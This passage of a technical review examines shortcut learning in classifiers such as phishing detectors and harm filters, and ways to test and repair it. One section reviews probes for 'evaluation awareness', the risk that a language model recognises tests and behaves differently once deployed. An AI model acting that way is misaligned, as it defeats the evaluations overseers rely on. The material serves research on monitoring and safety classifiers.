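They treat a model as relying on the artefact if the score is above 0.85 and as free of it if the score is below 0.1. These limits suit their experiments, in which they planted the artefacts themselves, but many real cases would fall between the two. The score is also not compared with a control, so it would be high for a classifier that reacts to any added text.

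A test of a phishing detector for error strings could run as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 benign and 1,000 phishing pages that were live when saved, show no error message and were not in the training data.
2. Make two copies of each page's raw code. Add "404 Not Found" to the start of the title in one copy and "250 Red Tiles" in the other. Both strings have 13 characters, made up of a three-digit number and two capitalised words. Check that the control string, and the words in it, do not predict either label in the training data.
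3. Run both copies through the detector's entire software, including any text cleaning, and record the log odds of phishing, s.
4. For each page, calculate s(error string) − s(control string). Average the differences separately for benign and phishing pages.
5. Count the benign pages that the detector flags with the error string but not with the control, and those for which the reverse is true.

Both copies should get the same label, since a working login page that steals passwords is still phishing if its title is odd. Any consistent difference between their scores is therefore a fault in the classifier. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 1,000 pages gives a 95% interval of about ±0.06 around the average difference.

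Testing the string on phishing pages as well as benign ones helps to interpret the result. If the score rises in both classes, the detector has learned to treat error messages as a sign of phishing. If the score rises for benign pages but falls for phishing pages, the detector may only be less certain about pages that look strange.

Changes in log odds are a better main measure than changed labels because they can reveal a shortcut even when no page crosses the threshold. The simple logistic regressions from the earlier section gave an error title a weight of 1.6 on the Aljofey data and 2.6 on Crawling2024. For a benign page with a 10% probability of phishing, adding 2.6 to the log odds raises the probability to 60%, which changes the label at a threshold of 50%. Adding 1.6 raises it to 36%, which leaves the label unchanged but brings the page much closer to a false alarm.

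Testing one string in one place is not enough to rule out a shortcut. The detector may respond only when the error message is the whole title, or only on short pages, because that is how error messages appeared in its training data. The tester should therefore also replace the whole title, use short pages, and try other strings such as "Account Suspended". With many strings, some will seem to have an effect by chance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which changes inputs to language models to look for hidden biases, uses paired statistical tests and corrects for these chance results.

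Even a thorough set of test strings would miss shortcuts that depend on other features. For example, the detector of Aljofey and colleagues uses the number of links in a page, and adding "404 Not Found" to a normal page doesn't change that number.

### Removing a feature without changing the meaning

Adding or deleting some features, such as the word "never" in a sentence pair, may change the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava asked GPT-4o to remove the feature with a small edit that preserved the relation between the sentences. A line of code then checked that the feature was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

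They counted a feature as used if removing it lowered the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the change was statistically significant. In the data, having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second raised the odds of the "contradiction" label tenfold. Even so, neither BERT nor RoBERTa used this combination by this criterion.

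Editing the text this way is less precise than inserting a string. When an example had several of the features, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each feature's effect. An edit can also change other properties of the text, such as its length.

A tester can check an audio classifier for a shortcut by comparing how well it recognises a sound with and without the suspected artefact mixed in. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports this comparison for classifiers trained on a target sound accompanied by a second one. For four of the five pairs, including applause with laughter, the classifiers recognised the target less often without the accompanying sound. For the fifth, dogs with a clock, there was no significant difference, although the researchers had planted that artefact in the training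 data too.

### Changing the style of a whole document

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) applied the same idea to writing style. It tested filters that select educational web pages for training language models. These filters are not safety classifiers, but developers build and use them in much the same way as filters for harmful documents. The best known, FineWeb-Edu, is a small network that imitates the 0-to-5 scores a large language model gave to a sample of pages. Developers commonly keep pages that score at least 3.

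The researchers had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average scores from two similar Nvidia filters rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

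According to the paper's abstract, FineWeb-Edu would reverse its decision for about 7% of documents and let in text that it would otherwise have excluded. The detailed results give 6% for FineWeb-Edu, and 5% and just over 7% for the Nvidia filters. Style alone appears to cause these reversals.

That conclusion holds only if the rewriting changed nothing but style. The study does not report a control in which the same model rewrote the documents in a neutral style. Qwen may have removed advertising and menus, or explained things more clearly, and a filter for educational text might reasonably give the result a higher score. The filters also read at most 512 tokens, so they could read more of a document's content in a more compact version. *RATE* (2024), which tests the models that score chatbot answers, uses rewrites and then rewrites those again. Comparing two rewritten versions would be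 fairer, because both would show traces of the model that wrote them.

The style preference may also come from the labels. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people score each of 100 documents using the labelling model's instructions, and their scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The documents were picked from those with the largest differences between the two versions, so the figure doesn't describe typical pages. But if the labelling model overrates an encyclopaedic style, a filter that imitates it perfectly will too. An insertion test detects the dependence on style but doesn't show whether the labels or the training caused it.

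### Scoring words with LIME and SHAP

An insertion test can only check a feature that someone already suspects is a shortcut. Attribution methods are meant to find such features by scoring how much each word in a text contributes to the prediction.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple formula g that adds up a weight for every word present, choosing the weights that minimise

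the sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The formula is limited to a few words, perhaps six or ten, and their weights are the explanation. The explanation describes the classifier's behaviour near this one text and may be wrong for other texts.

SHAP, which Dingfelder and Riess used on their detector, is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players. It adds the words one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over all possible orders. Suppose a detector gives a phishing probability of 0.2 to a page without "suspended" and "password", 0.3 to a page with either word alone, and 0.9 to a page with both. "Suspended" adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.35. "Password" also scores 0.35.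 The scores add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, but they don't show that most of the effect occurs only when both words are present.

A text of 20 words has more than a million possible subsets, so in practice the software relies on sampling or other approximations. For a linear classifier with independent features there is an exact formula:

SHAP score = weight × (value − average value).

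About 12.5% of the pages in Crawling2024 have a bad title. The weight for this feature is 2.6, so a bad title scores 2.6 × (1 − 0.125) = 2.3 in log odds, and its absence scores −0.3.

In a well-known early use of attribution on text, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of held-out messages. The attribution method LIME showed that it had classified one message largely by the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters instead. The project page *LIME* describes a different classifier, a random forest with 92.4% accuracy, that had the same fault. It also notes that the pattern is present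 in the test messages, which explains why held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem.

### Whether attribution finds unsuspected shortcuts

In the newsgroup case, a reader who saw "Posting" at the top of the list could tell that it had nothing to do with religion, even without suspecting the word in advance. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise used attribution to discover the source tag on the horse photographs. But these successes don't show how often attribution misses a shortcut.

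In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested how well attribution methods find shortcuts in text classifiers. They planted made-up tokens in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and confirmed that the trained classifiers followed the tokens almost perfectly. They then checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted tokens highest.

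For BERT, LIME found 98% to 100% of the tokens when a single token determined the label, but 59% to 88% when the label depended on two tokens together or on their order. A simpler method, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's numerical representation, found 87% to 100% on the same tasks. But on an older type of network trained on the toxicity data, this method found a single planted token at most 37% of the time. The methods can also contradict each other. In one review, one method ranked the word "eastwood" highest and two others ranked it lowest.

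These results show that a good method can put an artefact at the top of the list when the text contains it. They don't show whether a person would recognise it as an artefact. "Posting" is obviously out of place, but a phishing analyst might accept "suspended" as a sensible clue, since real phishing messages often warn about suspended accounts.

Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers that relied on a planted tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: a map of influential pixels, scores for named concepts, or the most influential training images.

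The table shows the median ratings of the faulty classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Participants without a warning | Participants told about possible artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Influential pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made participants more doubtful, but no group clearly rejected the faulty classifier. When participants were warned, only those who saw the concept scores clearly rejected it. The pixel maps also raised false alarms, often highlighting the tag when the classifier did not rely on it. They were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

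Adebayo and colleagues used only images, and a word is easier to recognise than a blur, so attribution is probably more useful for error strings and chat phrases than for compression marks or writing style. On present evidence, attribution is a good way to find possible shortcuts, but an explanation that looks sensible is no reason to trust a classifier.

Attribution can also use the results of a leave-one-dataset-out test. Fomin multiplies each feature's contribution to a prediction by its retention, so that features tied to one dataset rank lower. This changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98% of 1,000 prompts, but nobody has yet checked whether people find the new lists more useful.

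### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Influence functions score training examples instead of words. They estimate how a prediction would change if the developer removed one training example and trained again. Doing this for every example would take far too long, so the method uses a formula. For a training example z and a test example q,

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on an example, meaning how the loss changes as each of the model's weights changes. H, the Hessian, describes how those gradients themselves change from one setting of the weights to another. The influence is large and positive if a training step on z would also reduce the loss on q. If a phishing detector flags a harmless broken page, and the most influential training examples are all "404 Not Found" pages with the label "phishing", the tester has a strong lead.

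*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines this with pixel maps. In its experiment, a patch on training pictures of dogs caused the classifier to mistake a ship for a dog when the ship's picture had the same patch. The method looks for the training pictures that led to such a mistake and the parts of those pictures that contributed most to it.

The formula makes assumptions that neural networks usually violate, such as that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Large models also need an approximation of H. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested three such approximations in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or fact, to find the cases that a model got right only if it had trained on those sentences. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring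 training sentences came from the removed group.

The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction. The best figure was 51% for two other constructions, 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", and 35% for facts. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, better than every influence method, but did worse on most of the other tasks. Many of the sentences that didn't match were still loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

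Sindlinger and colleagues studied language models in pretraining, with one training run for each setting, so the percentages may not carry over to safety classifiers. The scores above are differences between the influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one, and this comparison is probably the study's most useful lesson for testers. For reflexives and one other construction, measuring influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. A tester could make the same comparison between the two copies of a page from an insertion test, looking for training pages that influence the copy with the error string more than the control.

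Error pages could be a hard case for influence functions because there are so many of them. If a detector has trained on 12,715 phishing pages with bad titles, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, since the detector can still learn the same rule from the others. Each page may have a low influence score even though the group determines the prediction.

### Cost, access and blind spots

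The four methods differ most in what the tester must have. An outside auditor can often run only those that need nothing except predictions.

| Test | Cost | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-dataset-out | One training run per dataset, which takes minutes for a probe but can be prohibitive for a large model | Training data from several sources, and the means to retrain | Artefacts that all the sources share, and the cause of any drop |
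| Insertion | Two or more predictions per example, without retraining | Predictions, preferably with scores | Artefacts that nobody suspects, and effects that pass through other features |
| LIME and SHAP | Often thousands of predictions per explained example | Predictions, and for some faster methods the model's weights | Artefacts that are absent from the chosen examples, are not words, or look like sensible evidence |
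| Influence functions | Gradients for the training examples, often for a sample of them | The model's weights and the training data | Artefacts spread over many similar examples |

A team with full access can run attribution on the classifier's mistakes, including those on a left-out dataset, to find new suspected shortcuts, and then use insertion tests to see which of them change the predictions. If no suspected shortcut has an effect but accuracy on new sources is still poor, the cause may be an artefact that nobody has thought of, a badly placed threshold, or examples unlike those in the training data.

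## What should be done with an artefact once it is found?

In Crawling2024, 6,322 phishing pages and 665 benign ones have titles such as "404 Not Found". A team training a detector on this set can collect the pages again, delete the error pages, remove the error text, relabel the error pages as invalid, or make them equally common in both classes. No study appears to have compared these repairs on phishing pages, but the counts from Dalton and colleagues show how four of them would change the training data.

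| Repair | Phishing pages | Benign pages | Invalid pages | What a detector can learn about error pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the error pages | 20,365 | 28,763 | 0 | Nothing |
| Strip the error text | 26,687 | 29,428 | 0 | Nearly empty pages are usually phishing |
| Relabel the error pages | 20,365 | 28,763 | 6,987 | They are neither phishing nor benign |
| Add benign error pages | 26,687 | 37,692 | 0 | An error title is no evidence either way |

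### Collecting again

A new crawl deals with the cause of the problem, but it can't recover the old pages, because most phishing sites disappear within days. The team would need to find new addresses and visit each one soon after someone reports it.

Even when a team collects the pages again, some will be errors. *PhishSim* (2022) describes a script that fetched newly reported pages from PhishTank every three hours, using ten months of reports. The script collected roughly 13,300 sites, and 9,034 remained after cleaning, which included removing error pages and empty pages. The team therefore still has to choose one of the other repairs for the remaining failures.

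### Why deletion alone can fail

The usual choice is to delete it. This removes examples whose label doesn't fit their content, and a script can automate most of the process. But people who browse the web will still open broken links, and the detector will have to classify the resulting error pages without having been trained on any.

In a logistic regression that starts with all weights at zero, a title that never occurs in training keeps a weight of zero, so the detector scores an error page by its other features, such as its length and number of links. Suppose that 20% of the remaining phishing pages (4,073) and 2% of the remaining benign pages (575) have almost no links. A training page with almost no links then has an 88% chance of being phishing. A bare error page also has almost no links, so the detector could flag it even though no training page had an error title.

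The team could run its title filter in the browser too, and skip every page the filter matches. A phisher could then avoid detection by giving a fake login page the title "404 Not Found". The filter would be safer if it skipped only matching pages with no form and no scripts.

Deleting the error pages also changes which phishing pages the detector learns from. The sites that hosts remove fastest are the most likely to be collected as error pages, so the training data would probably contain too few of them, such as sites that imitate the US Postal Service.

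### Stripping, relabelling and balancing

Stripping works when the artefact was added to an otherwise complete example. Removing the chatbot openings from DetectRL left usable abstracts and reviews, and removing a "saved copy" comment would leave a usable page. An error message, however, has replaced the page, so removing it leaves a nearly empty file still labelled "phishing".

A third label, "invalid", describes such a file correctly. A browser could treat it as "no warning", and a company that maintains a blocklist could schedule another visit. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue more generally that classifiers should be able to abstain, because a classifier that must choose between fixed labels loses nothing by guessing from weak cues. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than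 what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest that an option to abstain would reduce reliance on such cues, but did not test this.

Relabelling every page with an error title as "invalid" makes the title a perfect predictor of that label. A phisher can then use such a title to escape detection, as with the filter.

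The team could instead add benign error pages until the title no longer predicts the label. The set has 20,365 phishing pages and 28,763 benign pages without a bad title. To match that ratio, the team would need 8,929 benign error pages to go with the 6,322 phishing ones, which is 8,264 more than the set has. But the phishing error pages would still contain nothing that justifies their label. Hosts also use different error templates, so a detector could learn the templates common among phishing pages even after the titles were balanced.

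A better way to balance the data is to insert error text into the titles of some live pages from both classes, as an insertion test does, and keep their labels, which remain correct. For a detector in a browser, the best repair is probably to combine this with relabelling. The detector can then learn what a failed page looks like from the real error pages, while the altered live pages train it not to classify a page by error text alone.

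### A probe for evaluation awareness

A study of probes shows that this kind of balancing can work well, but that it is hard to prove it has worked. Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave differently once the test is over. Researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' prompts, and have taken high accuracy as evidence that the model represents the difference. But benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered answers, and users' prompts rarely do, so the layout predicts the label.

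Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design that crosses context (evaluation or deployment) with format (structured or free-form). Two of the four groups are the usual ones:

- Evaluation, structured: questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- Deployment, free-form: the first message of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with a language model.

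The other two groups break the link between format and label:

- Evaluation, free-form: the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
- Deployment, structured: ShareGPT messages that the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as multiple-choice questions or maths problems. An automatic sorting step first excluded messages that didn't suit any of these forms.

The ShareGPT messages originally had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for the benchmark questions, so Devbunova sampled them to give the two sets similar lengths and 1,076 prompts each. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token. One was trained only on the two usual groups, and the other on all four. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

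| Prompts | Correct label | Trained on the two usual groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified messages by their format in all four groups. Its false alarm rate on the reformatted messages was 94% to 95% at every layer reported. When DeepSeek-V3 made the ShareGPT messages formal and academic in tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none as "evaluation". It had therefore learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark and not just formal language.

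Another artefact initially hid part of the probe's dependence on format. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes added an answer to the question it was rewriting, for instance by filling in an "Answer:" field. With these answers present, the standard probe classified only 55–70% of the reformatted messages as "evaluation". After Devbunova removed them, the figure rose to 94–95%. Genuine benchmark prompts don't include their answers, so the added ones probably made the rewrites look less like a benchmark. Because one artefact can hide the effect of another, a team that removes one should repeat its insertion tests for the others.

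### What the repaired probe may have learned

Training on all four groups cut the false alarm rate on reformatted messages from 94.5% to 7.2%, so the new probe no longer relies on format alone. But the test examples were a random 20% of the same four groups, so the results don't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the probe learned the underlying context.

Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation group does, so a probe could label every prompt correctly by detecting ShareGPT content. It could also combine several narrower cues. Among the structured prompts, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the "deployment" ones and none of the "evaluation" ones, so its style predicts the label. Among the free-form prompts, the MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT messages because the length matching didn't include them. And unless each ShareGPT message stayed on the same side of the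 random split as its rewrite, the probe also trained on other versions of some test prompts.

The probe's perfect score on MuTual is suspicious. The opening line of a dialogue, without the question that follows it, contains little to show that it belongs to a test, so a probe that detects every such line may be detecting features specific to the dataset.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from the test collections AdvBench and HarmBench, and both classified every request as "deployment". Devbunova takes this to mean that such probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors. The result also counts against the view that the repaired probe detects evaluation, since it missed every one of these test prompts, which came from sources it had not trained on. However, many of the prompts are worded like a real user's request, which weakens this evidence.

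A stronger test would use chat messages from a new source and questions from a new benchmark, and would have the same language model rewrite prompts from both classes into both formats. The existing results show convincingly that the standard probe used a shortcut, but not what replaced that shortcut.

### Is every predictive word an artefact?

Breaking the link between format and evaluation is uncontroversial, because a test can have any layout. A word such as "bomb" is harder to deal with, because it is more common in harmful prompts but is also part of what makes some of them harmful.

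Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but a competent reader wouldn't rely on the word alone, since it may be negated or sarcastic. By this standard, if there are two labels, each word should occur equally often with both.

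They also calculate how strongly biased collection ties a word to a label. Suppose that someone draws examples from a balanced pool, and whenever "amazing" appears in a negative review, discards the review with probability r and draws again. The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" then becomes

1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.5, this share is 67%. A larger sample only brings the observed share closer to 67% and makes weaker biases statistically detectable. Such biases can affect classifiers. Gardner and colleagues took a classifier trained on SNLI and gave it single words without context. The 50 words most strongly associated with a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 least associated words did.

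By this standard, half the training prompts that contain "bomb" should be harmless. They could be about bath bombs, the history of Hiroshima or a film that bombed at the box office. The classifier would then have to use the rest of the prompt.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that nearly every word correlates with some label, so a correlation alone can't identify an artefact. In reviews by people who love pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" probably doesn't. Eisenstein calls the label invariant to a word if changing the word doesn't change the label. Correlations with such words are the ones worth removing, and finding them takes knowledge of the task.

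This test gives different results for "bomb" and "404 Not Found". Changing "How do I build a bomb?" to "How do I build a shed?" changes the correct label, so the correlation with "bomb" is at least partly legitimate. Adding "404 Not Found" to the title of a live login page doesn't change whether it is phishing.

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that full balancing is neither feasible nor desirable. Their example is a tiny training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once under each label, but a classifier can still memorise the word pairs. It may then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good".

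The same would happen with "bomb". After a developer balances the word, "build a bomb" still predicts harm and "bath bomb" still predicts harmlessness. The developer could balance these phrases too, but longer phrases would remain predictive. If the developer balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest prompt, the classifier would have nothing left to learn from.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue against the goal of perfectly balanced data because people rely on likely meanings when the context is missing. If someone types only "bomb instructions", it is reasonable to suspect harm, but a classifier trained on perfectly balanced data would have no basis for that suspicion. They accept that partial balancing can improve performance on new data, and they make an exception for social biases, such as those involving the identity terms that toxicity classifiers treat as abusive.

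Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation with "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately, but they object to it in systems that are supposed to understand language. A harm classifier has a practical purpose, so it may give "bomb" some weight. But unlike film reviewers, some people choose their words to get past the classifier, so its developers can't assume that the correlation will hold in use. Eisenstein's test seems the best guide to what should be removed, and counting predictive words, as Gardner and colleagues do, is a good way to find candidates.

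### Treating "bomb" and "404" differently

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes the distinction more precise with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label changes that label to the one the feature is associated with. "404 Not Found" is low on both. "Bomb" is high on necessity, because replacing it often makes a harmful request harmless, but low on sufficiency, because adding it to a harmless prompt seldom makes the prompt harmful.

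Their experiments used a model trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The irrelevant feature was "!!" at the end of the second sentence, which they had inserted so that it predicted one label. The necessary feature was the word overlap between the two sentences. For each feature, they split the examples into those with it and those without it, balanced the labels within each group, trained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Performance differed little between the groups for "!!" but a lot for word overlap, even though overlap no longer predicted the label in the training data. Examples with and without overlap seem to require different skills, which the model doesn't learn from balanced labels alone.

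They also erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing "!!" hardly affected accuracy, while erasing word overlap reduced it sharply.

A developer can safely make a detector ignore an error page's title, but shouldn't delete "bomb" from prompts or force a guard model to ignore it. The guard model needs more harmful and harmless training prompts that contain the word in varied contexts. Adding "bomb" to a prompt may change the correct label, so instead of using an insertion test, the tester should compare the model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts that already contain the word.

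Editing existing prompts is a cheap way to get such examples, but it can create new artefacts. Suppose that 80% of the prompts with "bomb" are harmful, and that editors rewrite them but keep the word. If an edit changes the label with probability s, the harmful share among the edited prompts is

0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s.

This is 50% if half of the edits change the label and only 20% if all of them do. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend edits that change the label about half the time. In a question-answering set they examined, where the median rate of label change for a word was 43%, most of the word correlations disappeared from the edited questions. In a set of film reviews where every edit changed the label, they found about as many correlations in the edited reviews as in the originals. The theory assumes that edits to different words are independent, which they admit is unrealistic.

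Combining the original prompts with an equal number of edited versions that all change the label would also split the prompts containing "bomb" evenly between harmful and harmless. But the words that editors add to make a prompt harmless, such as "for a history essay", would then predict the harmless label.

Results from medicine also support moderate use of balancing. *When More is Less* (2023) combined data from pairs of hospitals where a disease was more common at one than at the other. Making the disease equally common in both often improved performance on the worst-served group of patients, but not always. One drawback was that balancing meant discarding data. Balancing helped more consistently when the comparison held the size of the dataset constant.

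### Changing the training instead of the data

A team that can't fully repair the data can change how the classifier learns from it. The methods differ mainly in how much information about the artefact they need.

Group-robust optimisation needs the most. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe a version that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With error titles, it would work as follows:

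1. Divide the training pages into four groups by label and title: phishing or benign, with or without an error title.
2. Give every group the same weight.
3. Pick a group at random, draw a page from it and calculate the loss. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the classifier on that page in proportion to the group's weight, then return to step 3.

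If one group has an average loss of 2 and another 0.1, then with η = 0.01 the first group's weight is almost seven times the second's after 100 draws from each. Because groups with higher loss gain weight, a small group that contradicts the shortcut still affects what the classifier learns.

On MNLI, Sagawa and colleagues formed groups by label and by the presence of negation words such as "never". Their method raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.4% with ordinary training to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. Sampling each group equally often didn't help, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%. They also had to stop training early, because a large network can eventually fit every training example, and the group weights make little difference once the loss is close to zero in all groups.

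The method assumes that the labels are correct. In Crawling2024, the hardest group would probably be the 665 benign error pages. Nothing on an error page distinguishes phishing from benign except traces such as the host's template, so the method would push the classifier to learn those traces. The team should relabel the error pages before trying the method.

Other methods infer the groups from a classifier's mistakes. Just Train Twice, for example, trains an ordinary classifier, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second classifier with extra weight on those examples. Developers don't have to name the artefact, but they must assume that the mistakes are mostly examples that contradict a shortcut, and some may be label errors. If cloaking caused a scraper to save a bank's real login page as phishing, the first classifier might correctly call it benign, and training the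 second would then give the wrong label extra weight.

Last-layer retraining can help when a network has learned the intended concept as well as the shortcut, but its final layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Developers replace that layer with a new one trained on a small set of examples in which the artefact is equally common under each label, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Someone normally has to mark which examples in that set contain the artefact.

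Ravuru and Srivastava automated this step. They reused the short lines of code that had identified surface features in the text, and kept only the features that their edits had shown the classifier was using. For each feature, they took equal numbers of examples with and without it under every label. Retraining the last layer on these examples raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a test set for classifiers that rely on word overlap. On the toxicity data in CivilComments, the worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, the same as with groups that people had labelled by hand. The repair didn't help on the sentiment task, where they had found no feature that the classifier relied on. A team should therefore run an insertion test before attempting a repair.

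Invariant risk minimisation can be used without identifying the artefact, but it needs at least two sources in which the artefact's strength differs. Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 70% of examples from one source and 90% from another. A classifier using only this cue would fit the first source best with log odds of 0.85 and the second with 2.20. Ordinary training on the pooled data would settle on 1.39, which is overconfident for the first source and underconfident for the second. Invariant risk minimisation adds a penalty whenever scaling all the scores up or down would improve the fit to any one source, so it favours features that work equally well in every source.

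In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested it on three text datasets with three kinds of shortcut. When they reversed the shortcut in the test data, the method was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. On data where the shortcut still worked, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, and had themselves created the differences between most of the sources. Earlier studies they review used naturally occurring sources and found little or no consistent benefit.

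The two contaminated phishing sets could serve as sources, since an error title predicts the label more strongly in one than in the other. But legitimate features probably differ between them too, and the penalty would discourage the classifier from using those. The remedies that failed to close the gap between prompt-attack datasets are another reason for caution.

### How far the training methods generalise

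In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such methods work against subtler artefacts than a fixed string. They added three kinds of shortcut to reviews and other short texts: certain words, writing style, and the concepts discussed. For example, they put "honestly" in every five-star restaurant review and in no one-star review, with the share rising steadily in between. In the test data they reversed the pattern.

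Three of the models they tested were designed to resist shortcuts. A2R and CR are meant to select the part of the text that justifies the label. AFR trains a model until it overfits, then retrains the last layer on held-out examples, giving more weight to those the model predicted badly. The table shows how many points macro F1 (the average F1 over all classes) fell when the shortcut was reversed.

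| Shortcut | BERT | Llama 3 8B | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 31.0 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 30.9 |
| Name of a country or a city | 33.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 17.2 | 28.9 |
| Formal or casual style | 21.5 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 10.3 | 20.0 |
| Style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 33.4 | 8.4 | 36.2 | 21.6 | 31.6 |
| Opinion of a beer's aroma, when rating its feel in the mouth | 21.1 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 21.2 | 22.2 |

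No method resisted every shortcut. A2R almost ignored the place names, probably because it selects whole sentences and each name was in its own sentence. It did worse than plain BERT on style, which affects every sentence. An error message in a title resembles the place names, while the style of a language model that wrote only one class resembles the last two styles. So a developer who has tested a method on inserted words can't assume it will also work on style.

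AFR may have done poorly on "honestly" because every five-star review in training contained the word and no one-star review did, so those ratings had no contradicting examples to give more weight. WildGuardMix has the same gap, since none of its harmful responses is labelled a refusal. Reweighting can't supply the missing examples, so WildGuardMix's developers would have to write harmful responses that begin with a refusal. They could instead disable the components behind the shortcut after training, but that also requires such examples.
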